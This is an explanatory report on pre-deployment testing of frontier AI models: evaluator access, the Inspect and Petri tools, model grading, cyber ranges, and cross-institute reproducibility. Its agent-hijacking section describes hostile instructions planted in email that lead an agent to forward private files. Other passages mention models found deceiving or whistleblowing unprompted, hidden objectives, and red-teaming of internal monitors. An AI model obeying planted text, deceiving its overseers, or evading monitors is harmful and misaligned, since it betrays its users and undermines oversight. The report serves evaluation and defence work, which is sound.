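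*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, describes how independent groups had black-box access for several weeks to an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the preview dated 6 May. They did not test the final version, and no outside group had tested the smaller Flash models for the company when it wrote the report. The groups could turn safety filters down or off, but only as far as Google's public AI Studio platform allowed. They also gave the company their prompts and the model's responses, the kind of material the British institute wants to keep out of developers' logs. Google DeepMind said it used the early version to gather early insights and see where protections were needed. That is a reasonable use of an early version, but it doesn't show that the final model was safe.

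How well a test result from an early version applies to the released model depends on what the developer changed in between. Findings about safeguards go out of date fastest because refusal training and filters tend to change until late in development. Findings about capabilities should last longer. A dangerous skill found in an early version will probably still be there in the final one. Failing to find a skill is weaker evidence, because the skill may appear with further training.

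Longer testing gives the model more time to change before release. The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A partial remedy is to rerun the automated tests that need few resources on the final version and repeat the more resource-intensive tests only if the scores have changed. This works only if the developer stops changing the model at least a few days before launch.

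The same model can behave differently in a product. If the developer connects a new tool, relaxes a filter's threshold or sends some users' requests to another model, the earlier result no longer describes what people are using. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They want auditors to use statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the model they examined is the one in service. They do not expect this check at the lowest of their proposed levels, which corresponds to the best current practice.

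### What access evaluators have had

Both papers from January 2026 found that outside evaluators usually get little access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most have the same access as any member of the public, and testing more than a few weeks before launch is rare. METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes had the deepest access. As far as the authors knew, even this was limited to testing through the ordinary interface, with some helpful-only versions, some visible reasoning, a limited set of internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances on particular points.

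Charnock and colleagues found a few examples of grey-box access, in which companies had at various times let outsiders fine-tune a model, change how it selects words or see the probabilities it assigns to them. They knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had white-box access to a model whose developer keeps its weights private. Evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

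The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both. Charnock and colleagues also relied on public information, and the government institutes' arrangements are among the least public. NIST announced in May 2026 that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests that institutes get more access than most private testers. Still, the general picture had changed little by September, when Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third-party evaluations had typically tested checkpoints through an interface. Their examples include helpful-only versions and models that a developer was using only internally.

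### The proposed levels

The EU code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to fill the gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
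| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the methods of the internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also complete internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

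The paper presents AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as the state of the art, but both are more demanding than they sound. Evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week, which falls well short of AL1 regardless of what else Anthropic provided. AL2 combines practices that different companies followed on different occasions, so possibly no evaluator has ever had all of it at once. The paper still calls AL2 "clearly within reach", on the grounds that each piece has a precedent and existing technical and legal safeguards can manage most of the risk.

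Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which rates how much confidence an audit can support. The scale covers audits of a whole company, but the first level is close to a thorough pre-deployment test. It takes a few weeks to a few months and gives auditors access to several versions of one system, including its reasoning and probabilities. The second takes months and adds grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company. The third and fourth involve years of continuous oversight, and the fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues don't think either is feasible yet. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. A government institute that tests several companies' models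 a year would find even the second level expensive.

### Why developers hold back

Developers worry most about theft of a model's weights, which are a company's most valuable asset. Someone who steals them gets the model without its safeguards. Evaluators can do most white-box work without a copy of the weights by requesting activations and gradients through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. But researchers have shown that people can use this data to reconstruct parts of a model. Output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design.

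Trade secrets can leak in less technical ways too. Information about training data could help a competitor, and evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This objection applies directly to the institutes, which test the main rivals' models, although government rules on confidential information give companies some protection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the RUSI think tank, adds that attackers could steal an evaluator's login details and that access could continue after a test ends. It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information to do their job.

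Developers also need staff to build the special interfaces, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often while the same staff are preparing the launch. A longer test may delay the release. Companies may also have a less respectable reason to limit access, since deeper access is more likely to turn up something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage among the risks of wider access.

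They think that companies can manage these problems as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of what evaluators looked at and a staff member to coordinate the work. Technical solutions are less advanced. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that processes data without revealing it to the computer's owner. OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried evaluations using secure enclaves, but only on small systems not in public use.

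If companies won't grant more access, evaluators might be able to compensate with other resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this idea in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the auditor's size, which they used as a measure of computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had falsified a model's responses. When auditors tried to spot lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first layer of internals they could see, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar types of lie.

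Both sides can use these results in negotiations, but the experiments did not cover dangerous capabilities, so they offer little guidance there. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. The third used four language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Other evidence is also mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only the ordinary interface did not. They also cite research in which white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones.

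Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get whatever form of access the developer's own evaluators used, or an equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This partly addresses the security objection because the tools already exist inside the company, though they would still have to work safely for outsiders. Apollo, which tests models for developers, would benefit from the rule. The rule's weakness is that outside access depends on what the developer has done itself, so a company that never examined its model's internals would not have to let anyone else do so.

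## Which evaluation methods have come out of the joint work?

Institutes and developers have rarely designed a test together from scratch. More often, one side built a method and the other supplied models for it, adopted it or improved it. UK AISI wrote the software framework Inspect and runs its own cyber ranges. Anthropic built its auditing tool Petri on Inspect, and UK AISI used Petri to test an Anthropic model. The chemistry benchmark DualChem is closer to a joint product, but Scale AI, the company behind it, is a supplier to frontier developers and does not build frontier models.

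### Inspect

Testing a language model requires code that sends the questions, collects and marks the answers, and keeps a record. UK AISI wrote Inspect to do this for its own evaluations and released it as open-source software in May 2024. Its creator, JJ Allaire, said he wanted to give governments, researchers and AI companies a strong technical foundation for testing models together.

In Inspect, an evaluation is a "task" with three parts. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for the software illustrates them with a short question set on computer security:

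| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the questions and the answers to mark against | Asks how to store passwords safely; the target answer is a strong, salted hashing algorithm such as Argon2 or bcrypt |
| Solver | Gets an answer out of the model | Tells the model to reply briefly, as a security expert, then sends the question |
| Scorer | Marks the answer | Asks a language model whether the reply matches the target |

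If the model replies "bcrypt, with a unique salt for each password", a program that only compared the reply with the target text would mark it wrong because the wording differs, but a grading model should mark it right. Inspect repeats the process for every question and reports the share of correct answers.

Evaluators can change one part and leave the other two alone. In an older example from UK AISI's *Inspect* introduction, the solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. An evaluator could run the same questions with and without the reasoning and criticism stages to see how much they help. A score therefore measures a model and a solver together, so reporting only that a model "scored 60%" leaves out the solver.

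For an agent task, the evaluator replaces the single question with a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, looks at the result and continues. In the tutorial's example, a capture-the-flag challenge on an isolated Linux machine, the agent can run commands and Python code, submit up to three answers and exchange at most 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in what the agent submitted. The same model would probably score lower if it were limited to one submission and ten messages.

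The model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator specifies another grader. It may then repeat the mistake that produced a wrong answer, so the default is a poor choice for an institute. The tutorial's sample command uses a Google model to grade an OpenAI model's answers.

Inspect also lets an institute show a developer how it runs and marks a test without handing over the questions, because the framework is public but the dataset can stay private.

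Other evaluators have adopted Inspect. According to UK AISI's June 2026 account, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Other government bodies use Inspect, and METR built its cloud testing platform on it. More than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI has since published an *Engineering Playbook* on the other infrastructure evaluations need, including how to isolate untrusted code, control spending on calls to developers' models and host the largest open-weight models. The accounts of adoption are testimonials in the institute's own announcement, and the users it names are evaluators. There is less evidence that frontier developers use Inspect, and the clearest case is Petri.

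### Petri

Testing a model's propensities by hand is slow, because someone has to invent each situation, play the user and read the whole conversation. Petri automates most of this. A researcher writes a few sentences, called a seed, describing a situation to explore. One language model, the auditor, turns the seed into a realistic scenario, talks to the model under test and makes up the results of any tools that model tries to use. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Another model, the judge, then scores the full transcript against a fixed rubric.

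Anthropic based Petri on Inspect and first tried it on 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The tests found problems including deception and whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing without being asked. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Petri*, UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

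Petri's origin at Anthropic raises an objection, since a developer shouldn't supply the tool that measures its own product. Anthropic has partly answered this by handing Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit founded by Allaire, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which comes with more than 170 seeds, as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team based on Anthropic's original work. Anthropic also changed Petri so that evaluators can test a model inside the scaffold it would really have in deployment, which should make the scenarios harder for the model to recognise as tests.

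Petri is better at finding bad behaviour than at showing that a model has none. The auditor works from the seeds, so it may miss problems nobody thought of, and the judge can misread a transcript. The built-in seeds are also public, so a developer could train a model to behave well on them, deliberately or by accident. An institute therefore needs private seeds to get a meaningful clean result.

### Marking open answers with a model

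Petri's judge and Inspect's scorer both use one language model to grade another's work. Experts can grade a few hundred answers well, but they can't read thousands in the week or two an institute may have before a release.

The AI Security Institute's method uses expert rubrics and checks against human marks, and it depends on careful preparation. Each question needs a clear correct answer, which is hard to define when the answer may run to several paragraphs. The rubric has to list the essential components and any acceptable alternatives, so that incomplete answers can earn partial marks. Staff then revise the grading model's instructions until the model applies the rubric properly, and they check its marks for bias.

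A grader can agree with the experts on most answers and still give misleading scores. Suppose it agrees with them on 90% of answers, failing one right answer in ten and passing one wrong answer in ten. If a model gets half the questions right, the two kinds of error cancel out and it scores 50%. A model that gets 10% right scores 18%, because the grader passes nine-tenths of its right answers and a tenth of its many wrong ones. A model that gets 90% right scores 82%. The measured gap between the weak model and the strong one is therefore 64 points instead of 80.

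Evaluators can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates. They subtract the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers (10%) from the reported score, then divide by the gap between that rate and the rate at which it passes right answers (90%). For the weak model, (18 − 10) / (90 − 10) gives the true score of 10%. The correction fails if the error rates change from one model to the next. A grader calibrated on earlier models may pass more wrong answers from a new model that writes longer and more confident ones, so experts should mark a sample of each new model's answers. In mid-2025 UK AISI published a statistical framework for testing a grader's reliability and answering the evaluation's main question in the same analysis.

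Evaluators also use models to find out why a run failed. Inspect Scout, a tool from Meridian Labs, has a model read each transcript and answer a question about it, such as whether the assistant refused the request. UK AISI's tutorial suggests also using such scans to catch evaluation awareness and misconfigured test environments. An agent that failed because its test machine was broken should not count as incapable. The scanning model can also be wrong, so in October 2026 UK AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps a person check an interpretation against the transcript.

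### DualChem

Scale AI and the American institute announced their research agreement in February 2025, and the first benchmark from it, DualChem, came out 20 months later. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked which area of national security to begin with and the government chose chemistry. Scale provided the capacity to build tests and the government its knowledge of the risks. Experts assembled DualChem's 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

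DualChem consists of realistic questions whose purpose is unclear, on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale and worked alongside the institute, gave the example of protein synthesis, where the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one. A model can't do well by refusing everything, because legitimate chemists ask such questions every day.

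The models' accuracy was generally about 50% and at best 67%, but the most interesting results concern their judgement. Models differed significantly from the experts on how severe a question's risk was. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relationship.

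A high answer rate isn't a failure in itself, since the questions are ambiguous by design and many may deserve an answer. The missing relationship is more worrying. If Scale is right, a developer can't fix the problem by making its model refuse slightly more or less often, because the model would still be refusing the wrong questions.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Sehwag said the aim was to measure how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the question set doesn't test novices, so it can't show whether a beginner could follow the model's answers or would have found them with a search engine. A score of 67% also doesn't show whether the model got trivial questions wrong or failed on the steps that stop a real weapons maker.

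All these results are Scale's own. The company has kept the questions private so that models can't learn them, but this also keeps outsiders from checking the test. Scale also has a commercial interest in the method, since Fenkell offered to build similar tests in any domain the government cares about. He said the analysis and the policy decisions should stay with the government.

### Cyber ranges

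A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out a whole attack on a company's network, which involves getting in, looking around, stealing login details, moving to other machines and reaching something valuable. A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests only whether the agent can find one way in. In early 2026 UK AISI tested seven language models on two custom-built ranges. It has also published Inspect Cyber, a software package that makes cyber tasks for agents easier to build. The developers' main contribution has been to supply the models.

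In a long sequence, small differences in reliability add up. Take a range with 32 steps, and assume that all the steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

If evaluators count only complete attacks and run the range ten times, there is about a 70% chance that the 90% model will never succeed and so will look harmless. Yet a modest improvement in reliability raises its success rate to 19%, and another raises it to 72%. The average number of steps completed gives much earlier warning, because it has already reached nine while complete attacks are still rare. This supports UK AISI's recommendation to give partial credit.

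Step counts can mislead because steps are not equally hard. An average of 15 may mean that every run got stuck at step 16, and one better tool could then open up the rest of the network. Evaluators therefore need to report where agents stop as well as the average. A scoring scheme that expects certain steps in a certain order would also give too little credit to an agent that found a route the range's builders never listed. Results on one range do not carry over easily to other kinds of attack either. The institute found early on that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber security.

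How long an agent is allowed to work also affects the result. Evaluators normally cap the amount of text an agent can process, partly to control costs. UK AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models succeed more often when the cap is higher, and that evaluators need high caps to understand what these models can do. UK AISI later showed that raising the caps changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A cap that was generous for last year's model can hide much of this year's progress. The institute addresses the cost with an open-source tool, optstop, which keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are already precise enough.

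### Why the number of attempts matters

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model with a 5% chance per try:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 79% |

*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) reported that developers give models different numbers of attempts at each task. For capture-the-flag tasks, Anthropic reported whether a model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI reported whether it succeeded at least once in 12. OpenAI often allowed only one attempt in its tests of whether a model could help improve AI systems. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task on any one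 attempt would score about 79% by Anthropic's capture-the-flag method and 46% by OpenAI's. Readers who compare two companies' headline figures therefore need to check the number of attempts first.

The formula is also easy to misapply, because it needs the chance of success on each task rather than an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves one of ten tasks half the time and never solves the other nine, for an average of 5%. Twenty tries at each task would raise its success rate to about 10%, but applying the formula to the 5% average would predict 64%. Evaluators have to repeat every task several times to tell whether a model's successes are spread across the tasks or concentrated in a few.

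Scoring a model on the best of many attempts suits some threats better than others. In a capture-the-flag task, finding the flag confirms success, and failed attempts have no consequences. An attacker on a real network, however, might trigger an alarm with the first failure. A novice who gets 20 different recipes for a chemical, only one of them correct, may have no way of telling which one works. Where attackers can recognise success and try again with little effort or risk, the many-attempt score is the right one to use, because a single-try score will badly understate the danger.

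Red teamers can easily miss rare dangerous behavior. If a model does something dangerous 5% of the time, a red teamer who tries the scenario once will miss it 95% of the time. The team would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Agent hijacking

Repeated attempts matter especially when the attacker isn't the user. An agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and a message may contain text written to look like an instruction, such as one to forward private files. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it. Training the agent to refuse users' harmful requests doesn't solve this problem, because the user asked for nothing harmful.

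The American and British institutes have both worked on tests of whether an AI agent can be hijacked by text it reads. Broadly, the evaluator gives the agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, plants hostile text in something it will read, and checks whether it carries out the attacker's instruction. It also helps to check whether the agent still does its original job, since an agent that ignored all incoming text would resist the attack but be useless.

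The main lesson is that a fixed set of attacks understates the risk. Once a set has circulated for a while, developers can train against it, and a model may learn to resist those texts without getting better at telling data from instructions. Real attackers study the new model, see what it ignores and write something else. A fair test therefore needs people or programs that adapt their attacks to the system being tested. The same applies to tests of safeguards against misuse. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique for finding attacks that work across many harmful requests, even against the best-defended systems.

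The 5% example fits hijacking well because an attacker can easily send the same hostile message to 20 people's agents. If each agent has a 5% chance of obeying, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An average over different attacker goals can also be misleading. An agent that often falls for harmless tricks but rarely leaks a password might have the same average as a far more dangerous agent that does the opposite. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate for each kind of harm.

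### From test methods to common practice

Developers don't have to use the tools that institutes publish. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, is UK AISI's latest attempt to go beyond publishing tools. It followed a September speech in which the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The institute isn't trying to impose requirements. It wants to develop technical practices with companies and others, drawing on its three years of testing and its work with CAISSI, and hopes these could later inform formal technical standards.

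The institute's reason is that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Most of the methods above can run on any version of a model, but institutes have mainly used them on models about to be released. If a model can already cause harm while its developer is training it or using it internally, a test shortly before launch comes too late, and someone has to run the same tests on checkpoints during training.

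They would also need tests of the developer's internal controls, which matter most in that period. UK AISI has begun some of this work. In July 2026 it described how its Control Red Team attacks the monitors that frontier companies use internally. It also released ControlArena, a library of ready-made experiments for this purpose, in October 2025.

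## Do different evaluators get the same result from the same model?

Two institutes can ask the same model the same questions and report scores several points apart, because each makes many small choices about prompts, settings and marking. This matters because most decisions in pre-deployment testing rest on comparisons. UK AISI planned to test a model more deeply if it scored better than its predecessors, and a developer that doubts a worrying result will want to repeat the test. If a score changes by six points when another team runs the test, a six-point rise from one model to the next may come only from differences in how the test was run.

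Since 2024, government institutes have tested the same models together to study whether different evaluators get the same results. They work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

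### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the passage doesn't answer some of the questions; and MMMLU, which tests a model in 14 languages. They worked on two software platforms, the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes wanted to learn about the testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

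| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K the first results differed by more than five points, even though all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The staff exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. The institutes had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of that text. If a model needs 300 words to reach the right answer and the limit stops it at 250, the program finds no answer and marks the question wrong, even though the model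 could have solved it. After the fix, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger, and there was no bug to fix. The American team had spent more time improving its prompt, and it scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. Both scores are legitimate, but the British one is closer to what a user with a plain prompt would get, while the American one is closer to the best the model can do. The institutes concluded that evaluators should report how scores vary across prompts as well as a single number. The margins of error in the table are all below one point, so they greatly understate how much another team's result could differ.

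Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, which may have widened the gap. The network decided it needed native speakers, and its next exercise focused on languages.

### Languages and agents

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same nine members carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, in 2025. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although the agent exercise used some of the American institute's code.

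*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the work on agents. Singapore led the part that tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using Moonshot. Two models, labelled A and B in the report, worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages with simulated tools. An agent passed if it behaved safely, for example by refusing a malicious request or ignoring a hostile instruction planted in a file. Model A, the larger one, passed 46% of the time on average, and Model B passed 23%.

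These figures depended heavily on who did the marking. Native speakers and two language models marked the transcripts. One model's marks differed from the human marks on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. If an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, people failed it, but some grading models passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

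The human markers also disagreed with each other over whether sending someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it counts as a leak, and some were readier than others to mark a task "not applicable". The report gives two different English pass rates for Model A, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Each model did each task only once per language, so a two-point difference in pass rate represents about three tasks.

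Both agents scored higher at resisting planted instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found this was because the agents were worse at using tools in Farsi and often failed to carry out the harmful instruction. The team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A model can thus score as safer because it is less capable, and if one evaluator's tools work better than another's, the two could get different safety scores from the same model.

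In the second part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests in Inspect on two open-weight models, E and F. The tests were Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier Intercode, with 79. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
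| The benchmark | This made the biggest difference. Both models solved more than half of Intercode and about a tenth or less of Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Two other prompts | No significant effect |
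| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect overall, because the agents found ways round it |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |

Temperature probably affected the models differently because of their other settings. Model F's configuration already prevented it from choosing very unlikely words, so raising the temperature had less to act on. An evaluator who sets two models to the same temperature has therefore not necessarily treated them alike. (The report's closing recommendations name Model F as the sensitive one, but its detailed results and statistical analysis both point to Model E.)

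The result on token limits seems to contradict UK AISI's finding that higher limits matter a great deal, but these models were probably too weak to use the extra tokens. When Model E failed, it often repeated a failed plan until it ran out of tokens. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may behave differently and recommend trying several limits on a comparable model first.

Results varied between attempts more than the average scores show. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Two evaluators who each ran every task once would get different lists of solved tasks.

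Faults in the test setup also caused failures. A search of the logs found signs of faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the machine couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. An institute with a working connection might well have reported a higher score for the same model.

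Of the three exercises, the pilot most directly tests whether separate teams get the same score. The hacking tests show what can change a score, but the report combines the three institutes' runs, so readers can't tell how closely their results agreed.

### Two institutes on DeepSeek V4 Pro

A more natural comparison came in 2026, when CAISI and UK AISI each estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, trailed the best closed models. DeepSeek had also published its own results.

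| Evaluator | What it tested | Comparable earlier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber, science and maths | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

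CAISI (2026) combined its benchmark results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with unknown ability and each task as an exam question with unknown difficulty. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two, and the evaluators estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 (± 28) and Opus 4.6 scored 999 (± 27), so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

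The eight-month and five-month figures mostly measure different things. CAISI's figure is an average over five equally weighted fields, including cyber. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only cyber, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities. The set-ups also differed. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while CAISI capped its cyber benchmark at one million "weighted" tokens, a unit it defined itself.

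The institutes might still disagree on cyber alone, but their published results aren't enough to tell. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of its difficult hacking tasks, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. It gave no separate figure for the cyber gap and no score for Opus 4.5, the model that UK AISI found most similar. UK AISI's result on the simulated network attack is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to UK AISI's own estimate of five. UK AISI's headline range of "4 to 7 months", which covers both V4 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, therefore understates how far V4 Pro lags, though UK AISI considered the network attack weaker evidence than the 70 short tasks. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) read UK AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro's short-task score between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put the gap between five and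 eight months.

The two institutes' estimates for GLM-5.2 were more consistent. CAISI (2026) judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. UK AISI estimated that it was four months behind on short cyber tasks and just under seven months behind on the simulated network.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree more sharply about DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model scored 96% or 97% on three maths competitions in CAISI's suite, matching or beating Opus 4.6, but top models all score close to 100% on those tests, so the results hardly separate them. V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on tests that are not fully public, scoring 44% against 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, and 46% against 63% on a partly private set of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that favoured its model, or V4 Pro may have seen public test material in training.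 CAISI also had reason to want a large gap, since its job includes assessing foreign rivals. It committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those that favoured DeepSeek, but outsiders can't check a private test.

CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limits. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with another evaluator's score for a second model would therefore be a mistake. An estimate of how many months one model is behind another is safer, because the same institute tests both models under the same conditions and much of the effect of those conditions cancels out. Some of the effect remains if the conditions suit one model better. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort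 to draw out their best performance.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI avoided most of these difficulties by testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave one set of results. The institutes attached a wider margin of error to Kimi K3's overall cyber score than to other models' scores because that score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

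### How much chance alone can change a score

Even one team repeating its own test with identical settings will get different results, because models produce text partly at random. The effect is largest in long tests, which evaluators can run only a few times. For example, if one model finishes a cyber range in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10, which is about how some leading models did in 2026, the difference could be due to chance.

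The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which underlying success rates are compatible with such a result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* equals 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 runs:

1. *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) = 0.3 + 0.192 = 0.492.
2. The square root is √(0.021 + 0.0096) = 0.175, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.343.
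3. The divisor is 1 + 0.384 = 1.384.
4. The lower limit is (0.492 − 0.343) ÷ 1.384 = 0.11, and the upper limit is (0.492 + 0.343) ÷ 1.384 = 0.60.

With 3 successes in 10 runs, the first model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. With 6 in 10, the second model's could be from about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap a good deal, which doesn't prove that the models are equal, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If two equally good models had 10 runs each and 9 successes between them, chance would split the successes 3 to 6, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time.

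If a model fails all ten runs, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0% to about 28%. The simplest textbook method would give an interval of zero width, as if the model could never succeed.

More runs would make it easier to tell whether two evaluators' results differ. If one evaluator saw 30 successes in 100 runs and another saw 60, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, which don't overlap. UK AISI reported that one long run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. That is small relative to the institute's budget, though newer models may cost more, and running time may be the tighter limit before a release.

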